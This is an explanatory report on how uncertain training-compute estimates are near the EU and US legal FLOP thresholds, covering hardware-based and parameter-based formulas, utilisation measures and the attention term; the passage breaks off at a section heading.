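# Uncertainty in training-compute estimates near legal FLOP thresholds

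## Legal compute thresholds and the quantity they refer to

A training-compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law or regulation places extra duties on an AI model's developer. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed to train the model. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 operations, and several legal instruments in the United States have used 10^26. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold may have to notify a regulator, evaluate the model for dangerous capabilities and report serious incidents, but may have considerably fewer duties if the model stays just below it.

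Developers calculate a model's total training compute from how many chips they ran and for how long, or from the size of the model and the amount of data it processed. Outsiders who lack those records estimate it from whatever the developer has published. Both calculations carry errors, and people also disagree about which operations to count. These uncertainties don't matter for a model trained with 10^22 or 10^28 operations, but near a legal threshold, an error of thirty or fifty per cent can decide which duties apply.

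### Operations and speed

The unit of legal compute thresholds is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers that a computer stores in floating-point form. This form is a kind of scientific notation. For example, a computer can hold 12.345 as the integer 12345 with an exponent of −3 (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*).

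FLOP counts the total operations in a training run, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Pistillo and colleagues liken the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes a chip's FLOP per second the car's speed. The two are easy to confuse because many writers use "FLOPs" or "FLOPS" for both. The difference also matters in law. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the 2023 US executive order had one reporting rule for models, based on total operations, and another for computing clusters, based on operations per second.

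Their worked example uses an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Running at that speed for a week (604,800 seconds), one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A developer would therefore need about 53,000 A100s for a week, or about 4,400 for twelve weeks, to reach 10^25 FLOP, and ten times as many to reach 10^26. Chips do not sustain their peak speed in real training runs, so the actual number needed is larger.

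Heim and Koessler prefer the general term "operations" because developers could also train models with integer arithmetic. Most AI training used floating-point arithmetic when they wrote, but they note that this could change. The AI Act's threshold counts only floating-point operations, whereas the US executive order also counted integer operations.

### What happens in training

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure called the architecture. The parameters start out more or less random, and the model's output is gibberish until training adjusts them.

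The developer first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, the computer combines a stretch of tokens with the model's parameters through many multiplications and additions, producing a probability for each token that might come next. After "the Treaty of", a half-trained model might give "Rome" a probability of 5%. If the text does continue with "Rome", the computer scores the prediction using that probability. In the backward pass, the computer works back through the same structure to calculate whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would have improved the score. It then adjusts each parameter slightly in that direction and moves on to more text.

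A large training run repeats this over trillions of tokens. Almost all of the arithmetic happens in the two passes, and the amount grows with both the number of parameters and the number of tokens. Someone who knows those two numbers can therefore estimate the total without knowing anything about the chips.

Developers train models in stages. Pre-training is the long first run over a broad mass of text and other data. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, selected set, such as examples of helpful answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program grades them, and the computer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Producing those answers also takes forward passes, so part of the computation in this stage goes into generating text that the model then learns from. Developers also use existing models to write synthetic data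 for later training, which takes computation before the new model starts training.

The later stages of training can improve a model more than the compute they use would suggest. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Whether a legal total should include the compute used for these enhancements is a separate, contested question.

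### The figures in law

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and places the duties on providers. A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. Articles 51 to 55 contain the core of the scheme:

- Article 51 sorts out which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk".
- Article 52 lays down the procedure, including the provider's duty to notify the European Commission.
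- Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models at large and mainly concerns documentation and transparency.
- Article 54 makes providers from outside the Union appoint a representative within it.
- Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk: evaluation, assessment and mitigation of risks, reporting of serious incidents, and cybersecurity.

Under Article 51, a model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", roughly those of the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes such capabilities once the cumulative computation used for training exceeds 10^25 FLOP, though a provider can contest the presumption. The Commission may also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP under Article 51(1), based on other criteria, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

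A much lower compute threshold helps determine whether a model falls under the rules at all. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an indicative criterion for a general-purpose model is that its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The draft had used 10^22 FLOP, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Because the criterion is indicative, a model can exceed 10^23 FLOP without being general-purpose. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the example of a model that can only transcribe speech.

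American officials and legislators chose a higher threshold, 10^26 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set what Pistillo and colleagues describe as the first live compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. California's legislature passed a bill with the same figure, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The state enacted the figure in 2025 in a different statute, SB 53.

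| Figure | Instrument | Dates | Status | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | European Commission guidelines | Published 18 July 2025 | In use, indicative only | A model that generates language, or images or video from text, counts as general-purpose; Article 53 duties follow |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | Adopted June 2024; applies from 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 | In force | Rebuttable presumption of high-impact capabilities; Article 55 duties follow |
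| 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | US Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | Revoked 20 January 2025 | Developers had to notify the government and share security measures and test results |
| 10^26 operations, and a compute cost above $100 million | California SB 1047, as passed | Introduced February 2024 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Would have defined the models the bill covered |
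| 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning, and a cost above $10 million | California SB 1047, as passed | As above | As above | Would have covered new models made by fine-tuning a covered one |
| 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Took effect 1 January 2026 | Transparency and incident-reporting duties for developers |

The EU threshold remained at 10^25 FLOP after the Union amended the AI Act in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones many rules on high-risk AI systems but does not amend Articles 51 to 55. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the rules for general-purpose models keep their original timetable. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a Commission copy of the provision consolidated as at 27 July 2026, still gives the 10^25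 figure.

The Commission could change the number without a new statute. Article 51(3) requires it to amend the thresholds by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when technological developments make that necessary. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who favoured a revision. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission had not committed itself, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25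 in the following months. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that period by another three. The act can take effect sooner only if both say they will not object.

It is unclear whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, which Heim and Koessler treat as a reason to lower it. They see a reason to raise it if models just above it turn out to pose little risk, or if cheaper computation brings in many small developers.

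Meanwhile, the rules tied to the existing figure have become enforceable. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

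### Why legislators count operations

Training compute is arguably one of the few properties of an AI model that are both relevant to its dangers and measurable before anyone uses it. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the computation spent on a model and how well it predicts its data, and better prediction tends to bring broader capability. A developer can estimate the total before training begins because it has to reserve the chips, and according to Heim and Koessler, an outside party such as a cloud provider can check the usage without seeing proprietary details. The cost of computation also keeps most small firms and university laboratories out of scope. But compute is only loosely linked to capability, and even more loosely to harm. Some models with very large totals may be harmless and some with small totals may be harmful, and better algorithms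 weaken the connection every year. Heim and Koessler, like Pistillo and colleagues, therefore defend the threshold as a first filter for choosing which models to scrutinize more closely, not as a measure of risk.

### Three sources of doubt

Heim and Koessler call training compute easy to measure but acknowledge that no standard method for measuring it exists. They consider the exact details of the method uncritical because the compute used to train leading models grows about fourfold each year. That seems right for the field as a whole. At that pace compute doubles every six months, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two misdates when leading models cross a threshold by about half a year. But the legal position of a provider whose own estimate is 9 × 10^24 FLOP does depend on those details.

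The doubt about any such estimate has three sources, which call for different remedies.

A compute estimate can be wrong because its inputs are wrong. A developer may know exactly how many chips it used and for how many days, but only roughly what share of the chips' peak speed went into useful work. If the developer assumed 30% and the true share was 40%, the true total is a third higher than the estimate. Outsiders may also have to guess the number of chips, the number of parameters or the amount of data.

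The usual formula for estimating training compute multiplies parameters by tokens by six, which leaves out some of the arithmetic a model performs to relate the tokens in a long passage to one another. Exact parameter and token counts would not correct this error.

Two engineers can work from the same complete logs without error and still report different training-compute totals because they disagree about what to count. One might count only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommend. The other might follow Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the AI Act's preamble, and also include fine-tuning and synthetic data generation.

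Suppose a hypothetical developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and another 3 × 10^24 for synthetic data and fine-tuning, and its records are accurate to within 20%. If only pre-training counts, the total lies between 6.4 × 10^24 and 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model is below the EU threshold of 10^25. If everything counts, the total lies between 8.8 × 10^24 and 1.32 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model could be on either side of the threshold. Better records would narrow both ranges, but the developer would still need to know which compute counts.

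## Estimating from chips and time

The hardware-based method estimates a model's training compute from the chips that trained it. It multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, in FLOP. N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran, in seconds, and H is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second. U is the utilisation, the share of that peak speed used for operations that count.

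The annex to the European Commission's guidelines gives this formula as one of two methods. A 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues), recommends it as the regulators' main method because it works for any training technique and developers can apply it without revealing how they built the model.

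Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 Nvidia H100s for 30 days. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and 30 days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the chips would perform 2.56 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed. The total is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation and 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP at 35%, and it crosses the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP at 39%.

The margin for the other inputs is just as small. At 40% utilisation, the run passes 10^25 FLOP 18 hours before it ends, and with 250 fewer chips it would not pass that threshold.

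### Chip count and duration

The number of chips and the hours are usually the most reliable of the four inputs, and a developer can take them from its scheduling records or cloud bills. But a bill covers every chip the developer paid for, including any that were idle or doing other work for part of the time.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is unusually detailed about the difference between chips installed and chips used. The company pre-trained Beam, a language model, on 6,144 Nvidia GB300s. These chips come in racks of 72, and Reflection AI used 64 in each rack, keeping the other eight as spares and for less urgent jobs. An outsider who counted the 96 racks would assume 6,912 chips, which is 12.5% too many.

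Pre-training lasted 21.9 days, but only 77% of that time went into training steps that contributed to the final model. Of the five days lost, the cluster spent 1.7 on other work. The job was also interrupted 103 times. A typical recovery took just under ten minutes, and 103 recoveries of that length would total only about 17 hours, so most of the remaining loss presumably came from slower recoveries and from work lost in the failures. After a failure, developers return to the last saved copy of the model and repeat every step since.

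The chips also typically took 34 minutes after each restart to get back to 90% of their normal training speed, which lowered utilisation from 21% in steady running to 18% on average. With 18% utilisation and a peak speed of 2,250 × 10^12 FLOP per second per chip, pre-training comes to 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips trained for all 21.9 days, but 3.6 × 10^24 if they trained for 77% of that time.

The actual number of operations lies between those figures, because the chips also performed the steps that Reflection AI later had to repeat. Whether such steps count is a legal question. The Commission tells providers to count compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and a step that a crash erased presumably contributed nothing.

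Erben and colleagues think failures matter little for compute estimates. They cite an estimate that failures every three hours during the training of Meta's Llama 3 lowered utilisation by only about 1%. Beam's training failed less often, roughly every five hours, but lost far more time. A developer should therefore measure this loss rather than assume it is small.

Some developers change the size of the cluster during training. In its annex, the Commission tells them to apply the formula separately to each period with a constant number of chips and add up the results. If a developer uses 10,000 chips for 20 days and 6,000 for another 10 days, the correct figure is 260,000 chip-days. Using 10,000 chips for all 30 days gives 300,000, which is 15% too high.

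Compute is harder to estimate when a chip runs two jobs at once. The chip might train one model in 16-bit arithmetic while it generates text with another in 8-bit, and Erben and colleagues say current tools cannot measure each job's utilisation separately. They recommend that the developer use the peak speed of the smallest number format on the chip, which may overstate the total but is unlikely to understate it. They expect such sharing to be rare in the largest training runs, where memory is tight.

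### Peak speed

The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, which usually lists several. Choosing the wrong one can double the estimate.

Nvidia's recent chips have a feature called 2:4 sparsity, which lets them skip multiplications involving zero parameters when two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. The "sparse" peak speed on the data sheet includes the skipped operations, so it is twice the "dense" figure (about 1,979 × 10^12 FLOP per second for an H100, against 989 × 10^12). Developers usually train language models without this feature. If the developer with 10,000 H100s used the sparse figure by mistake, it would estimate 2.05 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, and its estimate would exceed the EU threshold even at 20%. The sparse figure is questionable even for a run that uses the feature, since Erben and colleagues would count only operations on non-zero parameters.

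Peak speed also depends on the number format. Halving the number of bits typically doubles the operations a chip can perform per second, so an H100 has a dense 8-bit peak of about 1,979 × 10^12 FLOP per second, the same as its sparse 16-bit peak. The EU guidelines count operations equally at any precision. If the example run used 8-bit arithmetic throughout and still reached 40% of the peak, the doubled total of 2.05 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore be correct.

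Few runs use a single format throughout. In the 4-bit recipe that *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) takes as a baseline, 16 of the 112 eligible layers stay in 16-bit arithmetic. The unconverted parts can take up much of the time. *Quartet II* (2026) compares training a small model on one consumer chip in 16-bit arithmetic with training it partly in 4-bit. The 4-bit version ran 1.85 times as fast but still spent about 60% of its time on operations that had not been converted to 4-bit. Neither format's peak speed applies to the whole of such a run, so a developer who wants an exact figure has to work out how many operations the run performed in each format.

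The usual way around this is to treat all the work as 16-bit. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) does so, dividing the model's operations per second by the chip's 16-bit peak even for 4-bit runs. The result can exceed 100%. The 16-bit run in *Quartet II* reached 92% of the chip's peak, so the 4-bit run reached about 170% by this convention. That value of U is valid as long as H is the 16-bit peak. Multiplying it by the 4-bit peak, which may be four times as high, would inflate the estimate by the same factor.

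If a cluster contains different types of chip, the Commission tells providers to average their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type. For 6,000 H100s and 4,000 of the older A100s, which peak at 312 × 10^12 FLOP per second, the average is 718 × 10^12. This method is accurate if both types reach the same percentage of their peak. If the H100s reach 35% and the A100s 45%, multiplying the average peak by the average utilisation of 39% overstates the total by 6%. Calculating each type separately avoids the error.

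### Utilisation

Utilisation is the least certain of the four inputs. Most training reports give model FLOP utilisation (MFU). Developers calculate it by multiplying the number of operations the model needs per token by the number of tokens the cluster processed per second, then dividing by the combined peak speed of the chips.

Chips fall well short of their peak because they have to wait for data from memory or other chips, and because some calculations cannot start until others have finished. Erben and colleagues put typical MFU for language models between 20% and 60%. Over that range, the 10,000 H100s could have performed from 5.1 × 10^24 to 1.54 × 10^25 FLOP. A narrower range may not settle the matter either. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) uses the 38–43% that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 as a guide for such estimates, and that range still includes values on both sides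 of the decisive 39%.

The 20–60% range is based on work from 2022, and some recent runs fall below it. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a language model trained on A100s, gives separate figures for each training phase, and Reflection AI does the same for Beam.

| Training phase | Source | Utilisation | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, pre-training | Reflection AI | 21% | Steady running |
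| Beam, pre-training | Reflection AI | 18% | All steps, including slow periods after restarts |
| Beam, passages of up to 32,000 tokens | Reflection AI | 13.7% | Median |
| Beam, passages of up to 512,000 tokens | Reflection AI | 7.7% | Median |
| EngGPT2, pre-training | *EngGPT2* | 21% | Average; 31% at best |
| EngGPT2, long-context training | *EngGPT2* | 14% | Average |
| EngGPT2, mid-context training | *EngGPT2* | 8% | Average |
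| EngGPT2, post-training | *EngGPT2* | about 8% | Calculated from total FLOP and chip hours |

A developer that applied the 21% utilisation from pre-training to the later phases would overestimate their compute by about half where actual utilisation was around 14%, and by a factor of more than 2.5 where it was around 8%. The later phases are often short, so this may not change the total much. For example, pre-training took 235,000 of EngGPT2's roughly 250,000 chip hours.

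The Commission's worked examples assume 50% utilisation, which is high compared with these figures. EngGPT2's training compute comes to a little under 6 × 10^22 FLOP using the measured utilisation for each phase, but 1.4 × 10^23 using 50% throughout, which is above the Commission's indicative criterion of 10^23 for a general-purpose model. The Commission presumably chose 50% for illustration, but a provider that copied it could misjudge whether its model exceeds a threshold.

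The annex also describes U only as the "average percentage of GPU utilisation". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip in all these examples. U should be the achieved share of peak speed, which is how Erben and colleagues define it, but common monitoring tools also use the name "GPU utilisation" for the share of time a chip was running any program at all. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that this second figure can be high even when a chip performs little arithmetic because it spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. If the monitoring tool showed 95% for the 10,000 H100s and the developer used that as U, the estimate would be 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

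A third quantity, hardware FLOP utilisation, counts every operation the chip performs, including some that MFU leaves out, mainly recomputation. The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass needs. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and recalculate them when the backward pass reaches them. Recomputing all of them takes roughly one extra forward pass. A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so full recomputation raises the total from about three forward passes' worth of arithmetic to four.

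Under the EU guidelines, providers need not count such recomputation. Suppose the 40% utilisation of the 10,000 H100s came from hardware counters, and the developer recomputed all activations. A quarter of the operations would then be recomputation, MFU would be 30%, and the total for EU purposes would fall from 1.03 × 10^25 to 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer recomputed only some activations, the total would be between these two figures. Reflection AI did not need recomputation for pre-training but recomputed all activations during reinforcement learning, so a developer may need a different correction for each phase.

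MFU is not completely standardized either, because developers count the operations a model needs per token differently. Reflection AI leaves out attention, the arithmetic that relates the tokens in a passage to one another, which it puts at about 2% of the total in Beam's pre-training. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for training systems, includes it. Attention's share can be much larger, such as 22% of the operations per token for the 8-billion-parameter model in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, with passages of 8,192 tokens. A run of that model with an MFU of 40% by the benchmark's method would have an MFU of about 31% by Reflection AI's.

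This also means that MFU does not come from the hardware alone. If the developer substitutes the definition of MFU for U, the number of chips and their peak speed cancel out:

C = N × L × H × (tokens per second × FLOP per token) / (N × H) = tokens × FLOP per token

A developer that multiplies its logged MFU back into the formula is in effect counting tokens and the operations per token. A wrong peak speed therefore doesn't affect the total if the developer used the same one to calculate MFU. For example, using the sparse peak in both places halves the utilisation but leaves the total unchanged. But such an estimate is not an independent check on one based on the model's parameters and data, because any mistake in the operations per token affects both.

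### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the chips spend most of their time generating answers for the model to learn from. This stage took 70–80% of training time in the runs that *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) analysed. The model generates one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch parameters from memory for each token, so memory speed limits generation more than arithmetic speed does.

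The chips also wait for one another, because some answers are much longer than others and in many systems training cannot continue until the last one is complete. In *History Rhymes* (2025), the chip that finished first was idle for about 76% of the generation stage. *TIDE* (2026) puts the loss from such waiting at up to 30% of all chip hours. If the model uses external tools, such as a search engine, the chips also wait for those, and *JigsawRL* (2026) reports that waiting for tools can take up more than half of the running time.

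Adding chips lowers utilisation. In the *Fast LLM Post-training* experiments, doubling the number of chips that generate answers made training only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. If the same chips also do the training, doubling them uses 54–67% more chip time for the same useful work.

Some systems generate answers on one group of chips and train on another so that both stages can run at the same time. The training chips may then sit idle when no answers are ready. *ReFlow* (2026) reports that they were idle 46.5% to 55.8% of the time in a standard system, and about 15% after the system's designers changed how it scheduled the work. Idle time in reinforcement learning therefore depends heavily on the software, and an outsider can't infer it from the chips.

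Even a developer with complete logs may lack an MFU figure that covers all of the computation. *Planner-R1* (2025) explains how to reconstruct training compute from the MFU recorded by VERL, a software framework for reinforcement learning. That MFU covers only parameter updates, not the generation of answers, so the reconstructed total is incomplete. *ThunderSync* (2026) likewise reports MFU for the training chips alone. Multiplying such a figure by the whole cluster's chip time would assume that the generating chips were equally efficient.

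This gap is large enough to affect Beam's legal position. Reflection AI used about 10,500 GB300s for around four weeks of reinforcement learning. In the largest configuration, 1,920 of them trained the model and 8,576 generated answers. At full speed for the whole period, all these chips together would have performed 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The company does not report utilisation for this stage, but 5% and a little over 11% both seem plausible. At the lower value, reinforcement learning added 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP to the 3.6 × 10^24 from pre-training, which leaves Beam below the EU threshold of 10^25. At the higher value, the two stages together would exceed the threshold, assuming that the law counts both the training and the generation of answers.

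### How the errors combine

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, small relative errors add up. If the developer overstates the number of chips by 2% and the duration by 5%, the estimate is about 7% too high. In general:

error in C ≈ error in N + error in L + error in H + error in U

where each error is a percentage of the correct value and can be positive or negative.

If the errors are independent, some will probably cancel out, and the typical error in the total is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose the peak speed is exact, but the chip count is uncertain by 2%, the duration by 5% and utilisation by 15%. The total is then uncertain by √(2² + 5² + 15²), or about 16%. In the worst case, with all three inputs too high by these amounts, the estimate would be 23% too high.

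Most of the uncertainty comes from the largest error, which is in utilisation. If the developer knew the exact chip count and duration, the total uncertainty would only fall from 16% to 15%. Measuring utilisation more accurately, so that its error fell from 15% to 5%, would reduce the total to about 7%.

Errors with a common cause do not cancel out in this way. The introduction to the Beam report gives 21% utilisation and, toward the end of pre-training, 92.3% productive time. Applying both figures to the 21.9 days gives 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP, 40% above the 3.6 × 10^24 calculated from the averages. Both figures are accurate, but they describe the run at its best, so both raise the estimate.

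Taking more measurements does not remove a bias they all share. Suppose a developer divides its training run into ten equal periods and estimates utilisation separately for each, with an independent error of 15%. The errors partly cancel, so the total is uncertain by only about 5%. But if the developer treated recomputation as useful work in all ten periods, every estimate is too high, and so is the total. An estimate based on thousands of hourly readings can therefore look very precise and still be off by a third.

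### Logs and forecasts

A developer that has finished training can add up the chip hours for each phase, leaving out idle time, and use the average utilisation for that phase. It must deduct idle time only once, so U has to be an average over the same hours that L covers. If L is the whole period from start to finish, that average must include the idle hours. Reflection AI's 18% is an average over training steps, so it has to be used with an L that covers only the hours of actual training.

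Regulators may not need logs for every chip. Erben and colleagues estimate that at 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes, and the records for individual chips become unwieldy. They suggest that regulators consider accepting average participation, average utilisation and total running time instead. These figures would be enough to check the multiplication, but a regulator would also need to know which operations the utilisation figure includes.

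Before training, the developer has to predict utilisation, usually from smaller test runs. Failures and slow restarts can make actual utilisation lower than predicted, and software improvements can make it higher. Reflection AI replaced the code for one routine operation and shortened each pre-training step by 10%. With a similar improvement, a developer that had expected 36% utilisation would reach 40%, and the 10,000 H100s would exceed the EU threshold in the same 30 days instead of staying below it.

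This assumes that the developer has fixed the length of the run. If it has fixed the amount of training data instead, lower utilisation makes the run longer but hardly changes the total computation. Training that would take 30 days at 40% utilisation takes a little over 34 days at 35%, and the useful computation is still 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. The errors in duration and utilisation then cancel almost exactly, and the developer can forecast the total more reliably from model size and the amount of data.

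## Estimating from parameters and training tokens

The architecture-based method needs only the size of the model and the amount of data. For a standard language model, the formula is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters rather than chips, and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The same model would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP at about 24 trillion tokens.

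### Where the six comes from

In a language model's forward pass, the computer multiplies almost every parameter by a number from the previous layer and adds the product to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations to process one token.

The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass because, at each parameter, the computer calculates how a small change in the parameter would affect the score and how a small change in the incoming number would affect it. The computer needs the second result for the same calculation in the previous layer. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass adds four operations to the forward pass's two.

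Adjusting the parameters takes some arithmetic too, but only once per batch of text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a batch size of 16 million tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest Llama 3 model, so the adjustment adds negligible computation per token. Erben and colleagues also consider it safe to ignore minor steps such as normalisation, which rescales the numbers between layers.

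The formula goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) and is now so common that published totals rarely provide an independent check on it. For example, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, 5.46 × 10^23 for Gopher and 5.63 × 10^23 for Chinchilla. Multiplying each model's parameters by its tokens and by six reproduces all three totals to within 1%, presumably because they were calculated that way.

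Researchers also disagree about which parameters belong in N. A language model has an embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues left this table out, while the later Chinchilla study counted all parameters. Some researchers still leave it out, as in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025). Looking up a token takes almost no arithmetic, but turning the model's final result into a probability for each token in the vocabulary takes the usual two operations for each entry in a table of the same size.

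For Llama 3.1 405B, such a table has about 2.1 billion entries, or 0.5% of the parameters. The share is 6.5% for the 8-billion-parameter version and could be a quarter for a model with one billion parameters. The choice therefore matters little near 10^25 FLOP but can matter near the Commission's 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models.

### The attention term

For an ordinary training run, the largest computation this estimate omits is attention. For each token, the model scores the relevance of every earlier token in the passage and adds their content together, weighted by those scores. These steps multiply values calculated from the text by one another, not by parameters, so an estimate based on the parameter count doesn't include them.

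The number of operations they take depends on the model's width, which is how many numbers represent one token. In the standard design, scoring one earlier token takes about 2 × width operations, and adding its weighted content takes another 2 × width. On average, a token has half the passage before it, so attention takes about 2 × width × context length operations per token in each layer, where context length is the number of tokens in the passage.

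A standard layer has about 12 × width² parameters and therefore needs 24 × width² operations per token for everything else. Dividing one by the other gives a simple rule:

attention ÷ everything else ≈ context length ÷ (12 × width)

The backward pass doubles both costs, so the ratio also holds for training as a whole. For the three sizes of Llama 3, it gives:

| Model | Width | Attention, as a percentage of 6ND, at 8,192 tokens | At 131,072 tokens |
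|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 17% | 267% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 8% | 133% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 4% | 67% |

The figures are somewhat high for the two smaller models, which have more parameters for their width than the rule assumes. Some developers also count attention to later tokens, which a language model masks out, and this doubles the attention term. That is probably how *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* arrived at 22% of all operations for its 8-billion-parameter model.

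Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the simple formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta reports. Erben and colleagues compare this with a detailed calculation that includes attention and gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7% more. They estimate that 5% of training used passages of about 131,000 tokens and the rest used passages of about 8,000. The rule above gives nearly the same answer, because 4.2% extra on 95% of the tokens and 67% extra on the other 5% add up to about 7.3%. Almost half of that increase comes from the long passages.

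Even 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP may be too high. Developers often pack several short documents into one passage, and Meta prevented tokens from attending to other documents in the same passage. Tokens therefore attend to fewer earlier tokens than the rule assumes. Whether the chips skip the computation for the excluded token pairs depends on the software.

A 7% difference has no legal consequence for Llama 3.1 405B, which is far above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP either way. But it would put a model estimated at 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP by the simple formula just over the threshold.

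Attention can also vary between models with similar numbers of parameters. The developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese language model, considered doubling its attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel, from 64 to 128. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that this would have raised the computation needed to run the model by 83% at a context length of 128,000 tokens. *Kimi K3*, the data sheet for its successor, lists a context length of more than a million tokens and a nonstandard attention mechanism in 69 of the 93 layers, so the rule does not fit that model.

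### The error in footnote 13

The European Commission offers 6 × parameters × tokens as an approximation of training compute for "some dense large language models". A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. In footnote 13 of the guidelines, the Commission counts such a model as large if its number of parameters is significantly larger than one twelfth of its context length, and says that attention is then negligible.

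Kaplan and colleagues, whom the Commission cites for the formula, set a different condition, which compares one twelfth of the context length with the model's width. This follows from the derivation above, where the ratio of attention compute to all other compute is context length ÷ (12 × width) and does not include the number of parameters.

The footnote appears to be a mistake. Practically every model passes its test, so the test cannot identify long-context training. At a context length of 131,072 tokens, one twelfth is 10,923. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, more than 700,000 times that number, so it passes, although attention at that length takes more arithmetic than everything else in the model combined. The model's width is 4,096, so a test based on width would correctly fail it. Even the smallest model in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, with 768 parameters, has nine times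 the number needed to pass at their usual context length of 1,024. A model with a billion parameters would need a context of 12 billion tokens to fail.

In another sign of hasty editing, footnote 13 of the July 2025 text refers readers to a footnote 16, but the last footnote is number 14, which cites Kaplan and colleagues.

A provider that relied on the footnote could wrongly conclude that its model was below the threshold. For example, it might train a model with the same shape as Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, half of them in long documents that fill a context of 131,072 tokens. The simple formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but attention adds roughly two-thirds, which brings the total to just over 10^25.

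The Commission's more general formula can avoid this. It multiplies the number of forward passes by the operations in one full pass, forward and backward, and a provider can include attention in the operation count. Erben and colleagues also recommend a more detailed formula if models are ever trained mainly on passages longer than 100,000 tokens.

### Active and total parameters

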